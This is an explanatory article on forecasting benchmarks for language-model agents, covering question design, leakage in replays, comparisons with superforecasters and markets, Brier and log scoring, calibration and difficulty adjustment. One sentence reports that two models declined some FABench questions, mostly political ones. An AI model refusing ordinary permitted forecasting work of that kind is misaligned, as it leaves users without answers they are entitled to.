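# Forecasting as a test of language-model agents

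## What a forecasting test asks of an agent

Forecasting tests measure how well an AI system can put probabilities on real events. The organisers write questions about outcomes the system cannot look up, collect a probability for each, and compare the answers with what happened. People have competed in tournaments of this kind for years. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now tested this way too, particularly as agents. An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as web search, over several steps before it answers.

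*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the agent's work as a loop. At each step, the model has a state, made up of the question and everything gathered so far, and picks an action, such as running a search or opening a page. The tool's result is added to the state, and the loop repeats until the model gives its forecast. If the loop has only one step and answering is the only action available, the system is a plain language model replying from memory. The survey therefore treats agency as a matter of degree, which depends mainly on how many kinds of action a system has and how far each action responds to the results of earlier ones.

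Models given the same tools differ a good deal in how much they use them. In FABench, the test described in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), eight models had the same search and reading tools and could make up to 100 tool calls per question. With every source enabled, Claude Opus 5.5 made about four calls per question and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made 33.

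### Questions, deadlines and resolution

A forecasting question needs precise wording, a deadline, and written rules for deciding the answer, which usually name the source to use. Resolution means deciding the answer by those rules once the outcome is known. "Will the British economy do well this spring?" is unsuitable as a test question because two honest people could look at the same figures and disagree about the answer.

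A question's rules matter most in unusual cases. One FABench question is whether the Seattle Seahawks will beat the New England Patriots in the opening game of the 2026 American football season. An overtime win counts as Yes and a tie counts as No. If the league postpones the game and the teams do not finish it by the end of 9 September, the question stays unresolved.

Organisers can borrow questions or generate them. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) takes some questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and generates the rest from public datasets using templates. One such question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. For each dataset question, it collects forecasts at eight horizons, from a week to ten years. Many tests use only yes-or-no questions, but the forecasting platform Metaculus also runs multiple-choice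 questions, where a system assigns a probability to each option, and numeric questions, where it gives a probability distribution.

A live test collects forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, so the answers cannot leak, but the organisers have to wait for the events to happen, sometimes for months. A replay, also called a backtest or pastcasting, can be scored at once because it uses questions that have already resolved. It poses them as of a past date and limits the agent to information that was public then. The danger is leakage, in which later information reaches the agent. This can happen through a search result or because the model's training data included the outcome.

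### One question from start to finish

One FABench question is whether the first official estimate of UK growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the first quarter. Growth here means the change in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. The forecast date is 1 July 2026, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes the estimate on 13 August.

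This test is a replay, because most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested came out after 1 July, several of them in September, and the answer was already public when those ran. The search tools returned only material that the environment had dated or screened as earlier than 1 July, and each model was instructed to forecast as if it were that date. A document's relevant date is when it was published, not the period it covers. The second quarter had already ended by 1 July, for example, but nobody had published its growth figure.

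Wang and colleagues publish no step-by-step record for this question. The reconstruction below uses documents that were public on 1 July to show what a competent agent could have done.

The agent starts with retrieval, which means choosing what to look for and finding the pages or data that bear on the question. The UK also publishes GDP monthly, and the April figure was out by 1 July, so data for a third of the quarter was already available. An agent that doesn't know this may use its calls on general commentary about the economy instead of searching for the April GDP bulletin. It is also worth finding the central bank's latest minutes, some business surveys, and the revised first-quarter accounts due on 30 June, the day before the forecast date.

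Tool use means operating the search engines, page readers, databases and code that the research requires. FABench supplies a search tool and a page reader. A search returns ten results by default, with at most 500 characters from each, and the reader returns up to 20,000 characters at a time unless the agent requests more. Opening the page matters in this case because the June bulletin from the ONS (2026) begins with growth over three months. A preview of its first 500 characters would end before the monthly figures, which were growth of 0.4% in February and 0.3% in March, then a fall of 0.1% in April.

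The three-month figure at the top of that bulletin, 0.7%, compares February to April with November to January. The question compares April to June with January to March, so the strong months of February and March are in its base period and make the 0.6% threshold harder to reach. A careless reader might take the 0.7% as a sign that the answer will be Yes because it is above the threshold.

If GDP in January is set at 100, February is 100.4, March about 100.7 and April about 100.6, so the first-quarter average is 100.37. If May and June are flat, the second-quarter average is 100.6, which is 0.23% higher. The ONS publishes growth to one decimal place, so a Yes needs a published figure of 0.7%, which means growth of at least 0.65% before rounding.

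| Growth in May and again in June | Second-quarter growth | Published figure | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0% | 0.23% | 0.2% | No |
| 0.2% | 0.43% | 0.4% | No |
| 0.4% | 0.63% | 0.6% | No |
| 0.5% | 0.73% | 0.7% | Yes |

The economy would have to grow by slightly more than 0.4% in May and again in June. May's growth counts for more in this calculation because it raises output in both months.

Reasoning means working out from the evidence how a situation is likely to develop. Here the agent must judge whether two such months in a row are plausible, when the figure for February, the best of the three recent months, was 0.4%. The Bank of England's minutes, published on 18 June as *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026), give reasons to doubt it. The Bank judged April's fall to be consistent with a partial reversal of the first quarter's strength. A survey index of business activity had dropped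 below 50, the line between growth and contraction, for the first time in more than a year. Bank staff estimated underlying growth in the second quarter at around 0.2%.

Judgment means weighing conflicting evidence and turning it into one probability. The CBI (2026), a business lobby group, said on 12 June that the 0.7% confirmed "a strong start to the year" but that the pace was unlikely to last. The early indicators for May were mixed. ONS found more shoppers on the streets than in April but also a sharp rise in planned redundancies. The Bank's 0.2% estimate of underlying growth does not rule out a strong headline number, because its staff had also put underlying growth at about 0.2% in the first quarter, and the published figure for that quarter was 0.6%. An agent that went straight from the Bank's estimate to a 1% chance would therefore be overconfident. Something like 5% looks defensible,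 though another careful forecaster might say 3% or 10%.

Finally, the agent gives its answer in a fixed format: a probability of 0.05, a point forecast of perhaps 0.3% growth, and a short explanation. FABench scores only the probability.

On 13 August the ONS's *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 0.4%, and the question resolved No. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), so lower is better. A forecast of 0.05 scores 0.0025 on this question, while a forecast of 0.5, which favours neither outcome, scores 0.25.

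The UK economy was flat in May and grew by 0.3% in June. According to LiveSquawk's *Strong June Helps UK Economy Post Solid Q2 Growth*, a market news report, forecasters had expected it to shrink by 0.1% in June. An agent searching on 1 July could not have found this result. The surprise didn't affect the answer here because growth was far from the threshold, but if the question had been whether quarterly growth would exceed 0.3%, the June figure alone could have decided it.

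Two later documents show why the rules and the forecast date have to be so exact. The ONS's *GDP quarterly national accounts, UK* (2026) revised the quarter to 0.5% on 30 September. The answer would still be No, but revisions are often larger than that. ONS reports that since 2000 the average gap between the first and final estimates, in either direction, has been 0.27 percentage points. If the rule specified only "UK growth in the second quarter", the answer could be disputed for three years. The ONS (2026) monthly bulletin of 16 July gave the first figures for May. A replay set at 1 July has to exclude it, even though it came out four weeks before the answer.

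### The people agents are compared with

The general public is the easiest group to recruit. Karger and colleagues recruited 500 people through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person answered 20 questions in a survey that took about an hour. Each question received 49 answers on average, and the researchers used the median as the public's forecast.

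Superforecasters are people selected for a top record in forecasting tournaments. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 of them to forecast on the same pool of questions under different conditions. The superforecasters had nine days, and about halfway through they could see and discuss one another's forecasts and reasons. A gap between the two groups therefore reflects time and teamwork as well as skill, as does a gap between an agent and "humans" in any comparison that does not say how long the humans had.

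Metaculus supplies two other comparisons. One is with its community, the users who compete on the platform, and the other is with its Pro Forecasters, hand-picked professionals who answer around 100 questions in each Metaculus tournament for AI systems.

The last group is traders on prediction markets such as Polymarket. They buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract costs 30 cents. A trader who thinks the event has a 40% chance expects to collect 40 cents, a profit of 10 cents, and so has a reason to buy. A trader who thinks the chance is 20% has a reason to sell. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, and the price at which they balance can be read as a probability, here 30%.

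That reading is approximate, because fees and the cost of tying up money until the event resolves distort the price a little. Thin trading is a bigger worry. Among the 33 questions that Wang and colleagues took from Polymarket, the total traded over a market's life ranged from $732 to $40.5 million, with a median of about $10,400. A price from the bottom of that range may reflect the views of a handful of people. For their comparison, they used the price about a minute before the forecast date, so that traders and agents had the same cutoff.

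### History: from fixed questions to open ones, 2020–2024

The earliest tests of this type did not involve agents. For *ForecastQA*, Jin, Khanna and colleagues (2020) paid online workers to write questions from news articles published in 2019. The workers had to word each question so that, before its article appeared, it would have been about the future. The researchers hid the article and let the models search only news from before the question's date. Other workers checked that a reader of the earlier news could make an educated guess but could not be certain. Removing the 31% of questions that failed this check left 10,392. The best model, built on the early language model BERT, chose the right answer 60.1% of the time, about 19 percentage points below people, and access to the news helped only slightly.

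Autocast, which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2022, also paired resolved questions with a fixed collection of dated news, but it drew the questions from forecasting platforms. Danny Halawi and colleagues added a search step in 2024. According to Karger and colleagues, a language model in this system wrote queries for a news service, filtered the articles for relevance and summarised them, and a model then reasoned from the summaries to a probability. The system's accuracy came close to that of human crowds.

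Halawi's questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and within months the newest models had training data from after that period. Any fixed set of questions eventually becomes outdated in this way. Karger and colleagues responded with ForecastBench. From 2024, they released 1,000 unresolved questions every two weeks and scored the forecasts as the answers came in.

In the first comparison with people, on 200 of those questions, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.096, where lower is better. The public scored 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. The model's prompt included the current market price for questions taken from markets; without those prices, it scored 0.136. Adding news articles to the prompt did not improve the score. None of the models in that round could follow up on search results.

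## The argument for forecasting as a general test

The organisations that run forecasting tests usually claim that the tests measure more than forecasting. Metaculus says on its page about FutureEval, its testing programme for AI systems, that a prediction requires finding information, modelling the world, reasoning under uncertainty and good judgement. Wang and colleagues point out that agents already gather information, reason and use tools in other work, and argue that forecasting requires all three at once. *FutureX* (2025), in which a team from ByteDance and three universities introduced a live test with about 500 questions a week, calls prediction "the ultimate touchstone" for agents that have to solve problems in a changing world. FutureSearch, a company that builds web-research agents, makes the boldest claim in *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, which describes forecasting as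 a test that "evaluates intelligence in a fully general way".

The argument has four premises:

- A good forecast needs retrieval, tool use, reasoning and judgment, so weakness in any of them lowers the score.
- Nobody knows the answer when the agent forecasts, so the agent cannot have memorized it.
- Events decide who was right, and no human or model has to judge the quality of an answer.
- Planning and risk assessment depend on the same skill.

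Some supporters add that the test will never become too easy, which is a separate question. An agent cannot memorize an answer that is still unknown, and this follows from the design of a live test, as does most of the premise about grading. The claims that weakness in one ability lowers the score and that good forecasters make good planners can only be shown with data.

### What a live test guarantees

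Together AI's *Back to The Future* (2025), which introduced a test called FutureBench, argues that models cannot have memorized the answers because nobody can train a model on data that does not exist yet. Strictly, the answer only has to be unknown, as the UK growth figure was on 1 July. Memorization is ruled out only in live tests, not in replays such as FABench.

Even in a live test, a model can learn patterns in a question set without knowing any of the answers. FutureSearch noticed that when a large institution has announced something and the question is whether it will happen within three months, the answer is almost always No. A model that learned this pattern would do well on such questions without any research. Some of that is real knowledge, since governments are slow, but it's much less than the general ability that forecasting is supposed to test.

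*FutureX* has a related difficulty because it builds many questions from templates, such as which car will hold a given rank on a Chinese review site on a given date. If the ranking barely moves, an agent can answer by copying yesterday's list. The team dropped the most stable lists, such as all-time box office rankings, and it varies the rank and the date.

Before a forecast can be graded, someone has to establish what happened. FutureSearch reports that Metaculus annuls roughly 8% of its questions because of ambiguity or other problems. FutureSearch resolves its own questions with a panel of language models, which made 4 errors on 100 questions that an expert had resolved by hand. Models therefore do some of the judging, but only to establish what happened, not to rate the agent's answer.

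The design does remove the need for an answer key. In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) explain that other tests become harder to grade as AI systems improve. Few people can check the solution to a very hard mathematics problem, and a model used as a grader has to be stronger than the model it grades. In a forecasting test, researchers can ask a question that no expert can answer today and grade the answers later by looking up a number.

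### Whether the skill carries over to planning

Metaculus argues that FutureEval shows how far to trust an AI system when it calls an event likely, or a risk small enough to ignore. Decisions clearly depend on beliefs about what will happen, but the questions in a test can differ greatly from the ones a planner faces. *FutureX* questions resolve within about a week, and they include the day's top ten films and the most popular saloon cars in China. *FutureX* claims that its score directly measures whether an agent performs like a professional analyst, which goes well beyond what such questions can show. Metaculus largely avoids entertainment questions, which brings its test closer to the decisions planners make.

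A planner also has to compare what would happen under different choices, whereas a standard forecasting question asks only what will happen. Evidence for this premise would have to link agents' forecasting scores to the quality of their plans or risk assessments.

Risk assessment depends on the probabilities themselves being right, which a good accuracy score does not guarantee. Wang and colleagues report accuracy on the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which a constant 50% forecast gets 50 and a perfect one gets 100. Claude Opus 5.5 scored within one point of GPT-6 Astra. But the average gap between a model's probabilities and how often the events happened was 11 percentage points for Opus and about 6 for Astra. That difference would matter to a company deciding whether to insure against a risk that the agent puts at 5%.

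### Comparison with tests that have known answers

Supporters often contrast forecasting with three well-known tests of agents: BrowseComp for search, GAIA for general assistance and SWE-bench for code. All three consist of problems that somebody has already solved.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes BrowseComp as 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. Each question has a short correct answer, and a grading model checks the agent's answer against it. The leaderboard site Steel.dev lists a top score of 92.2%, from July 2026. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that papers, logs and leaderboards increasingly expose the questions and answers.

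An agent working on BrowseComp can stop once it has found pages that match every clue. Because a forecasting agent never finds a page that settles the question, it has to decide when further searching is no longer worthwhile and what to conclude from documents that disagree.

Known answers do make an agent's errors easier to diagnose, though. For BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, annotators checked which documents support each of 830 answers. Researchers can therefore tell whether an agent missed the evidence or found it and still got the answer wrong. Annotators can't identify the documents that support an answer about an event that has not happened.

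GAIA consists of 466 questions that someone might give an assistant, such as how many patients a particular acne trial enrolled, according to a US government website. In 2023, people answered 92% correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. The best agent in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reached 64.8% on the 165 public questions. GAIA includes images, audio and spreadsheets, which forecasting questions rarely require. But it gives an agent that is 60% sure of a correct answer the same mark as one that is 99% sure, whereas forecasting also rewards agents for knowing how sure to be.

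*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks built from problems that developers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code so that the project's own tests pass. The fixes are public, so they can end up in training data. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI probed models from three companies on a hand-checked set of 500 of these tasks. Every model could reproduce the original fix or details of the task's wording for at least some of them.

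The grading was also flawed. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4%, such as tests that required a function name the task never mentioned. It recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that leading models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

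A live forecasting test has no public solution to leak. Faulty questions also tend to do less damage than faulty coding tasks, because organisers can annul an ambiguous question, while a broken coding task penalises correct answers until somebody notices. But a forecasting agent has to commit to a forecast without feedback, whereas a coding agent can usually run the program and see whether its fix works, even though the grading tests stay hidden.

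An important weakness of forecasting as a test is that a single answer reveals less than it does in coding. A working fix for a difficult bug is decent evidence of skill, but a 90% forecast of something that then happens could easily be luck. FutureSearch estimates that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one.

The comparison also makes "fully general" hard to defend. Forecasting questions can come from almost any field, but the answer is always a probability or something similar. An agent could be excellent at producing such answers but unable to repair a program.

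### One score for several abilities

The premise that a good forecast needs every ability could mean that an agent has to be good at everything to score well, or only that improving any one ability would raise its score.

Suppose a test has 20 yes-or-no questions, and one public document bears on each. Sixteen of the documents point to the correct answer and four to the wrong one. An agent that has read a question's document should therefore assign 80% probability to the answer it points to, while an agent that has not found the document should assign 50%.

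Agent A is strong in search and weak in judgment. It finds all 20 documents but trusts them too much, assigning 95% probability to whichever answer each one supports. Its squared error is 0.0025 on each of the 16 questions where the document is right and 0.9025 on each of the other 4. The total is 3.65, so its Brier score is 0.1825.

Agent B has good judgment but searches poorly. It finds only 15 documents, of which 12 are right, and correctly puts 80% on what they suggest. Those 15 questions add 12 × 0.04 plus 3 × 0.64, or 2.40, to its score. It puts 50% on each of the remaining 5, which adds 0.25 per question. Its total is also 3.65.

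| | Says 80% after reading a document | Says 95% after reading a document |
|---|---|---|
| Finds all 20 documents | 0.1600 | 0.1825 (agent A) |
| Finds 15 documents | 0.1825 (agent B) | 0.1994 |

Better search or better judgment lowers the error in every row and column, so the modest version of the premise holds here. The demanding version fails because strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other. Developers also can't tell from the score which ability to improve. If agent A's developers saw only its score of 0.1825 and bought a better search engine, they would gain nothing.

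Looking at the individual forecasts would show that agent A is overconfident, since its 95% forecasts come true only 80% of the time. It would not reveal agent B's flaw, because B's probabilities are sensible given what it has read. A 50% forecast doesn't show whether the agent missed a document or there was nothing to find.

FABench has a real case that looks similar. With every source enabled, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57.5 on the Brier Index and Kimi K3 scored 57.2. Without tools, they scored 55.0 and 51.4. Kimi K3 was among the models that read the most in the test, while Opus read less than one page per question. The scores do not show whether Opus's advantage without tools came from knowledge, reasoning or judgment.

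Even the modest version of the premise depends on which questions are asked. *FutureX* sorts questions into four levels and rates how much planning, reasoning and searching each level requires. All three ratings are "weak" at the lowest level, where the agent picks from a few options, and only the highest level is "strong" on all three. Results from the summer of 2025 fit these ratings. At the two lowest levels, which list the possible answers, models without tools did well, and one of them beat several agents that could search. Tools helped much more at the third level, where the agent must produce its own answer.

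At the top level, even the strongest models often scored zero. One task at that level was to predict the value of a day's purchases through the trading link between the Shanghai and Hong Kong stock exchanges. Such a figure may be close to unpredictable, so it is hard to know how much of the failure was due to the models' lack of skill.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026) object in *ForecastGym* that, in live tests where each system does its own searching, the score combines what a system found with how well it reasoned. In their experiments, the choice of search service affected the Brier score more than the choice of model did. Xu and colleagues add that prompts, interfaces and the way a system combines several forecasts can also produce gains. A high score may therefore be partly due to components other than the language model.

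Tests with known answers have the same problem. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant can solve most GAIA questions with different combinations of abilities, since it may remember a fact or look it up. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5's score rose from 55.9% to 70.1% when the researchers replaced a keyword search tool with a better one. The problem matters a great deal to anyone who wants to improve the agent or draw conclusions about the model inside it, but hardly matters to somebody choosing an agent to use as it is, because they need the whole task done.

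One remedy, proposed by Together AI, is to change the agent framework, the tools or the model while keeping the other two the same. Metaculus does something similar on its model leaderboard, where every model gets the same simple prompt and usually the same news search service. This makes the models easier to compare, but the ranking is weak evidence of how well a model would conduct its own research. Metaculus tournaments, in which developers enter bots they designed, test the whole system.

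Another remedy is to score the research as well as the forecast. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can reach the right answer from invented evidence, or find good evidence and turn it into a bad probability. It gives separate marks for the forecast, for the sources and, where an agent draws a diagram of causes, for whether the diagram includes the events that turned out to matter. AI agents produce the reference material for the last two marks after the outcome is known. Human annotators check the events in it, but the estimates of how much each event mattered remain approximate. An agent can also lose marks for taking seriously a possibility that was reasonable at the time but did not happen.

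## How forecasts are scored and questions resolved

Developers usually know how a test will score their agent's forecasts. If an agent could improve its score by reporting 90% when its evidence supports 70%, a developer who wanted to win would build it to exaggerate. Organisers therefore need a scoring rule that gives an agent its best expected score when it reports the probability its evidence supports.

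### Why honesty is the best policy

The Brier score is such a rule. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. If the event happens, the squared error is (1 − p)², and if it does not, the squared error is p². Weighting the two by their probabilities gives the expected score:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not contain p, so the forecaster's report cannot change it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Since lower scores are better, the forecaster does best by reporting their actual belief. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

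If q is 0.7, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected score of q(1 − q), or 0.21, which is the error that remains because the event itself is uncertain. Reporting 0.9 adds 0.2², or 0.04, for a total of 0.25. Reporting 0.5 also gives 0.25, so exaggerating by 20 percentage points scores as badly here as expressing no opinion.

Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. One is average absolute error, the average distance between forecast and outcome. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, shows that forecasters minimize their expected error under this rule by reporting 0% or 100%, whichever is closer to the true probability. Another is accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, which scores forecasts of 51% and 99% the same. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, advise using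 accuracy only as a sanity check.

The other common strictly proper rule is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. As Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, it is 0 for a forecaster who put 100% on the correct outcome and minus infinity for one who put 0% on it. The table gives the expected scores of a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7.

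| Reported probability | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.30 |

The Brier and log scores differ most on rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Metaculus prefers the log score because one of its main aims is to forecast unlikely events with large consequences.

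Paleka and colleagues use an imaginary test to illustrate how little weight the Brier score gives to rare events. The test has 50 questions about events with a 5% chance and 50 about events with a 50% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but gives each of the others a 50% chance scores 0.125. One who gives each rare event a 5% chance but cuts the error on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10, which is better. If the rare events are disasters, the first forecaster may well be more useful.

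### Scores relative to other forecasters

A log score of −0.6 could be excellent on a hard question but poor on an easy one. The Metaculus Peer score accounts for difficulty by comparing each forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. It is the average difference between the forecaster's log score and the others', multiplied by 100. A head-to-head score makes the same comparison between two forecasters.

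Suppose one agent forecasts 80% and another forecasts 60%. If the event happens, the first agent gains 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 29 points. If it does not, the first agent loses 100 × ln(0.4/0.2), or about 69 points. On average, the first agent gains about 9 points if the true probability is 80% and loses about 10 if it is 60%. Each agent still maximizes its expected score by reporting the probability it believes, because it cannot affect the other's log score.

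Metaculus combines head-to-head scores into a skill score for its model leaderboard. It arbitrarily sets GPT-4o's score to zero, so a model that scores zero has matched GPT-4o and may still be a useful forecaster. Metaculus counts only forecasts from the first year after a model's debut, because models tend to get worse as their training data ages.

### The Brier Index

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs ForecastBench, found that people struggled to interpret Brier scores. A score of 0.086 means little to most readers because its units are squared probabilities. In early 2026 Kučinskas and colleagues therefore introduced the Brier Index:

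Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A Brier score of 0.086, the superforecasters' result at the time, becomes about 70.6 on the index. Someone who always gave 70.6% to events that happened and 29.4% to events that did not would get the same score. The index differs from the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who always gave 51% to events that happened and 49% to events that did not would be on the right side of every question but score only 51.

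Because of the square root, the same drop in Brier score adds more points to the index when the score is already low. Lowering the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24 adds 1.0 points, and lowering it from 0.10 to 0.09 adds 1.6. Straight-line projections therefore depend on which scale the analyst uses. When FRI switched to the index, its projected date for models to match superforecasters moved from March to May 2027, although no forecast had changed.

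Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper, but corrected this in March 2026 after readers objected. On a single question, the index is 100 minus the absolute error in percentage points, so it rewards exaggeration. This problem shrinks quickly as questions accumulate, and with ten independent questions the forecast with the best expected score is already very close to the honest one. ForecastBench takes the square root only after averaging the Brier scores, so the index and the average Brier score produce the same ranking.

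### Calibration and discrimination

Two agents can have the same Brier score for different reasons. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Discrimination means giving different probabilities to questions that turn out differently. To measure them separately, researchers sort the forecasts into bins, typically ten, and check how often the events in each bin happened. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, use this split:

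Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration error is the squared gap between a bin's average forecast and its share of Yes answers, averaged over all forecasts. Discrimination, which Bosse and colleagues call refinement, is the squared gap between a bin's share of Yes answers and the overall share, averaged the same way. Uncertainty is the overall share of Yes answers multiplied by the overall share of No answers, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

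The split distinguishes the two hypothetical agents that tied at 0.1825 in the earlier example. If half the answers are Yes and the documents point each way equally often, uncertainty is 0.25 for both. Agent A, which said 95% where 80% was right, has a calibration error of 0.15², or 0.0225, and discrimination of 0.09. Agent B, which missed a quarter of the documents, has no calibration error, but its discrimination is only 0.0675. Agent B's developers would know that its forecasts carry too little information.

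Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, applied the split to four agents on BTF-2, a replay with 1,417 questions.

| Agent | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
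| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

Uncertainty is about 0.20 in every row. Grok, which completed only 1,300 of the questions because of technical failures, was the best calibrated of the four and the least accurate. Liptay and colleagues compare it to a meteorologist who ignores the radar and forecasts London's average chance of rain every day. Those forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a particular day.

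Better forecasting can worsen calibration. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 questions, each asking whether a particular cardinal will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one in 100 is elected. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others. One in five of the 10% forecasts comes true, so this forecaster looks miscalibrated, but the forecasts are clearly more useful and their Brier score is lower, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

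In a small test, even a perfectly calibrated agent can appear miscalibrated by chance. Wang and colleagues measure calibration in FABench by grouping forecasts into ten bins and averaging the absolute gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events occurred. With 287 questions, a bin holds about 29 on average. If a perfectly calibrated agent spread its forecasts evenly between 0% and 100%, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 6 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's gap of about 6 points is therefore little evidence of miscalibration, but chance would rarely produce a gap as large as Claude Opus 5.5's 11 points.

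Calibration can also be misleading when questions cover different topics. Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the standard decomposition of the Brier score suits repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. Suppose an agent says 70% on 50 political questions, half of which resolve Yes, and 70% on 50 sports questions, 90% of which resolve Yes. Overall, 70% of the questions resolve Yes, so the agent looks perfectly calibrated even though its probabilities are off by 20 percentage points on both topics.

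### Comparing systems that answered different questions

Even within one test, systems may answer different sets of questions. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some FABench questions, mostly political ones, and Wang and colleagues scored each model on the questions it answered. ForecastBench fills in missing forecasts with 50% and leaves out models that answer fewer than 95% of the questions.

ForecastBench has a larger problem because it sets new questions every two weeks. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds write in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the superforecasters who took part in 2024 and the latest models have no questions in common. If the models' questions were easier, the models would get better Brier scores without being better forecasters.

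ForecastBench estimates how hard each question was and subtracts that estimate from the forecaster's Brier score. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes two methods for estimating difficulty. The one for prediction-market questions uses the market's squared error. If the market price implied a 30% probability and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.49. A forecaster who said 40% has a squared error of 0.36 and an adjusted score of −0.13, which is better than the market's score of zero.

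Questions generated from datasets have no market price. For these, a statistical method called two-way fixed effects estimates one number for each forecaster's skill and one for each question's difficulty. This works because some models answered questions from several rounds.

Suppose superforecasters scored 0.10 in 2024, and an older model scored 0.14 on the same questions. In 2026 the older model scores 0.18 on a new set, so the new questions appear to be 0.04 harder. A new model that scores 0.13 on them would get an adjusted score of 0.09, which is better than the superforecasters' 0.10 even though its raw score is worse.

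This calculation assumes that the new questions are 0.04 harder for everybody. If superforecasters would have found them only 0.01 harder, they would have scored 0.11 and beaten the new model. It also assumes that the older model has not deteriorated. A model whose knowledge is out of date will do worse on new questions, which makes the questions look harder than they are and newer models look better than they are. ForecastBench reduces this risk by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

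When no model answered both sets, the comparison has to go through a chain of models, and each link adds error. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters were compared this way. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the comparison is "extrapolated, not head-to-head". The objection matters because the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, relies on this adjustment.

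There is some evidence that the adjustment works. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench's data and code, describes simulations in which FRI knew each forecaster's true skill. The ranking by adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the ranking by ordinary Brier scores.

The market method is fair only if a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus also tested this assumption on 423,396 forecasts and found that it did not hold. When the market's squared error rose by 1 point, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.67. Part of that difference could arise because less extreme forecasts have smaller errors when the market is badly wrong. But forecasters also did best relative to the market when its price was closest to 50%, a measure of uncertainty that does not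 depend on the outcome.

A system could therefore gain from receiving more of the uncertain questions. The effect was tiny for the superforecasters. Correcting for their mix of questions would change their adjusted market score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favour.

Published index values are not comparable between dates, however. After subtracting difficulty, ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of its whole question pool and converts the result to the Brier Index. On 11 August 2026 that average was 0.0769, so the superforecasters' adjusted score of −0.0173 became 0.0769 − 0.0173 = 0.0596, which gives an index of 75.6. Their index in April was 80.3. It fell because the pool's average difficulty rose by 37%, while their forecasts and adjusted score stayed the same.

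### How many questions a test needs

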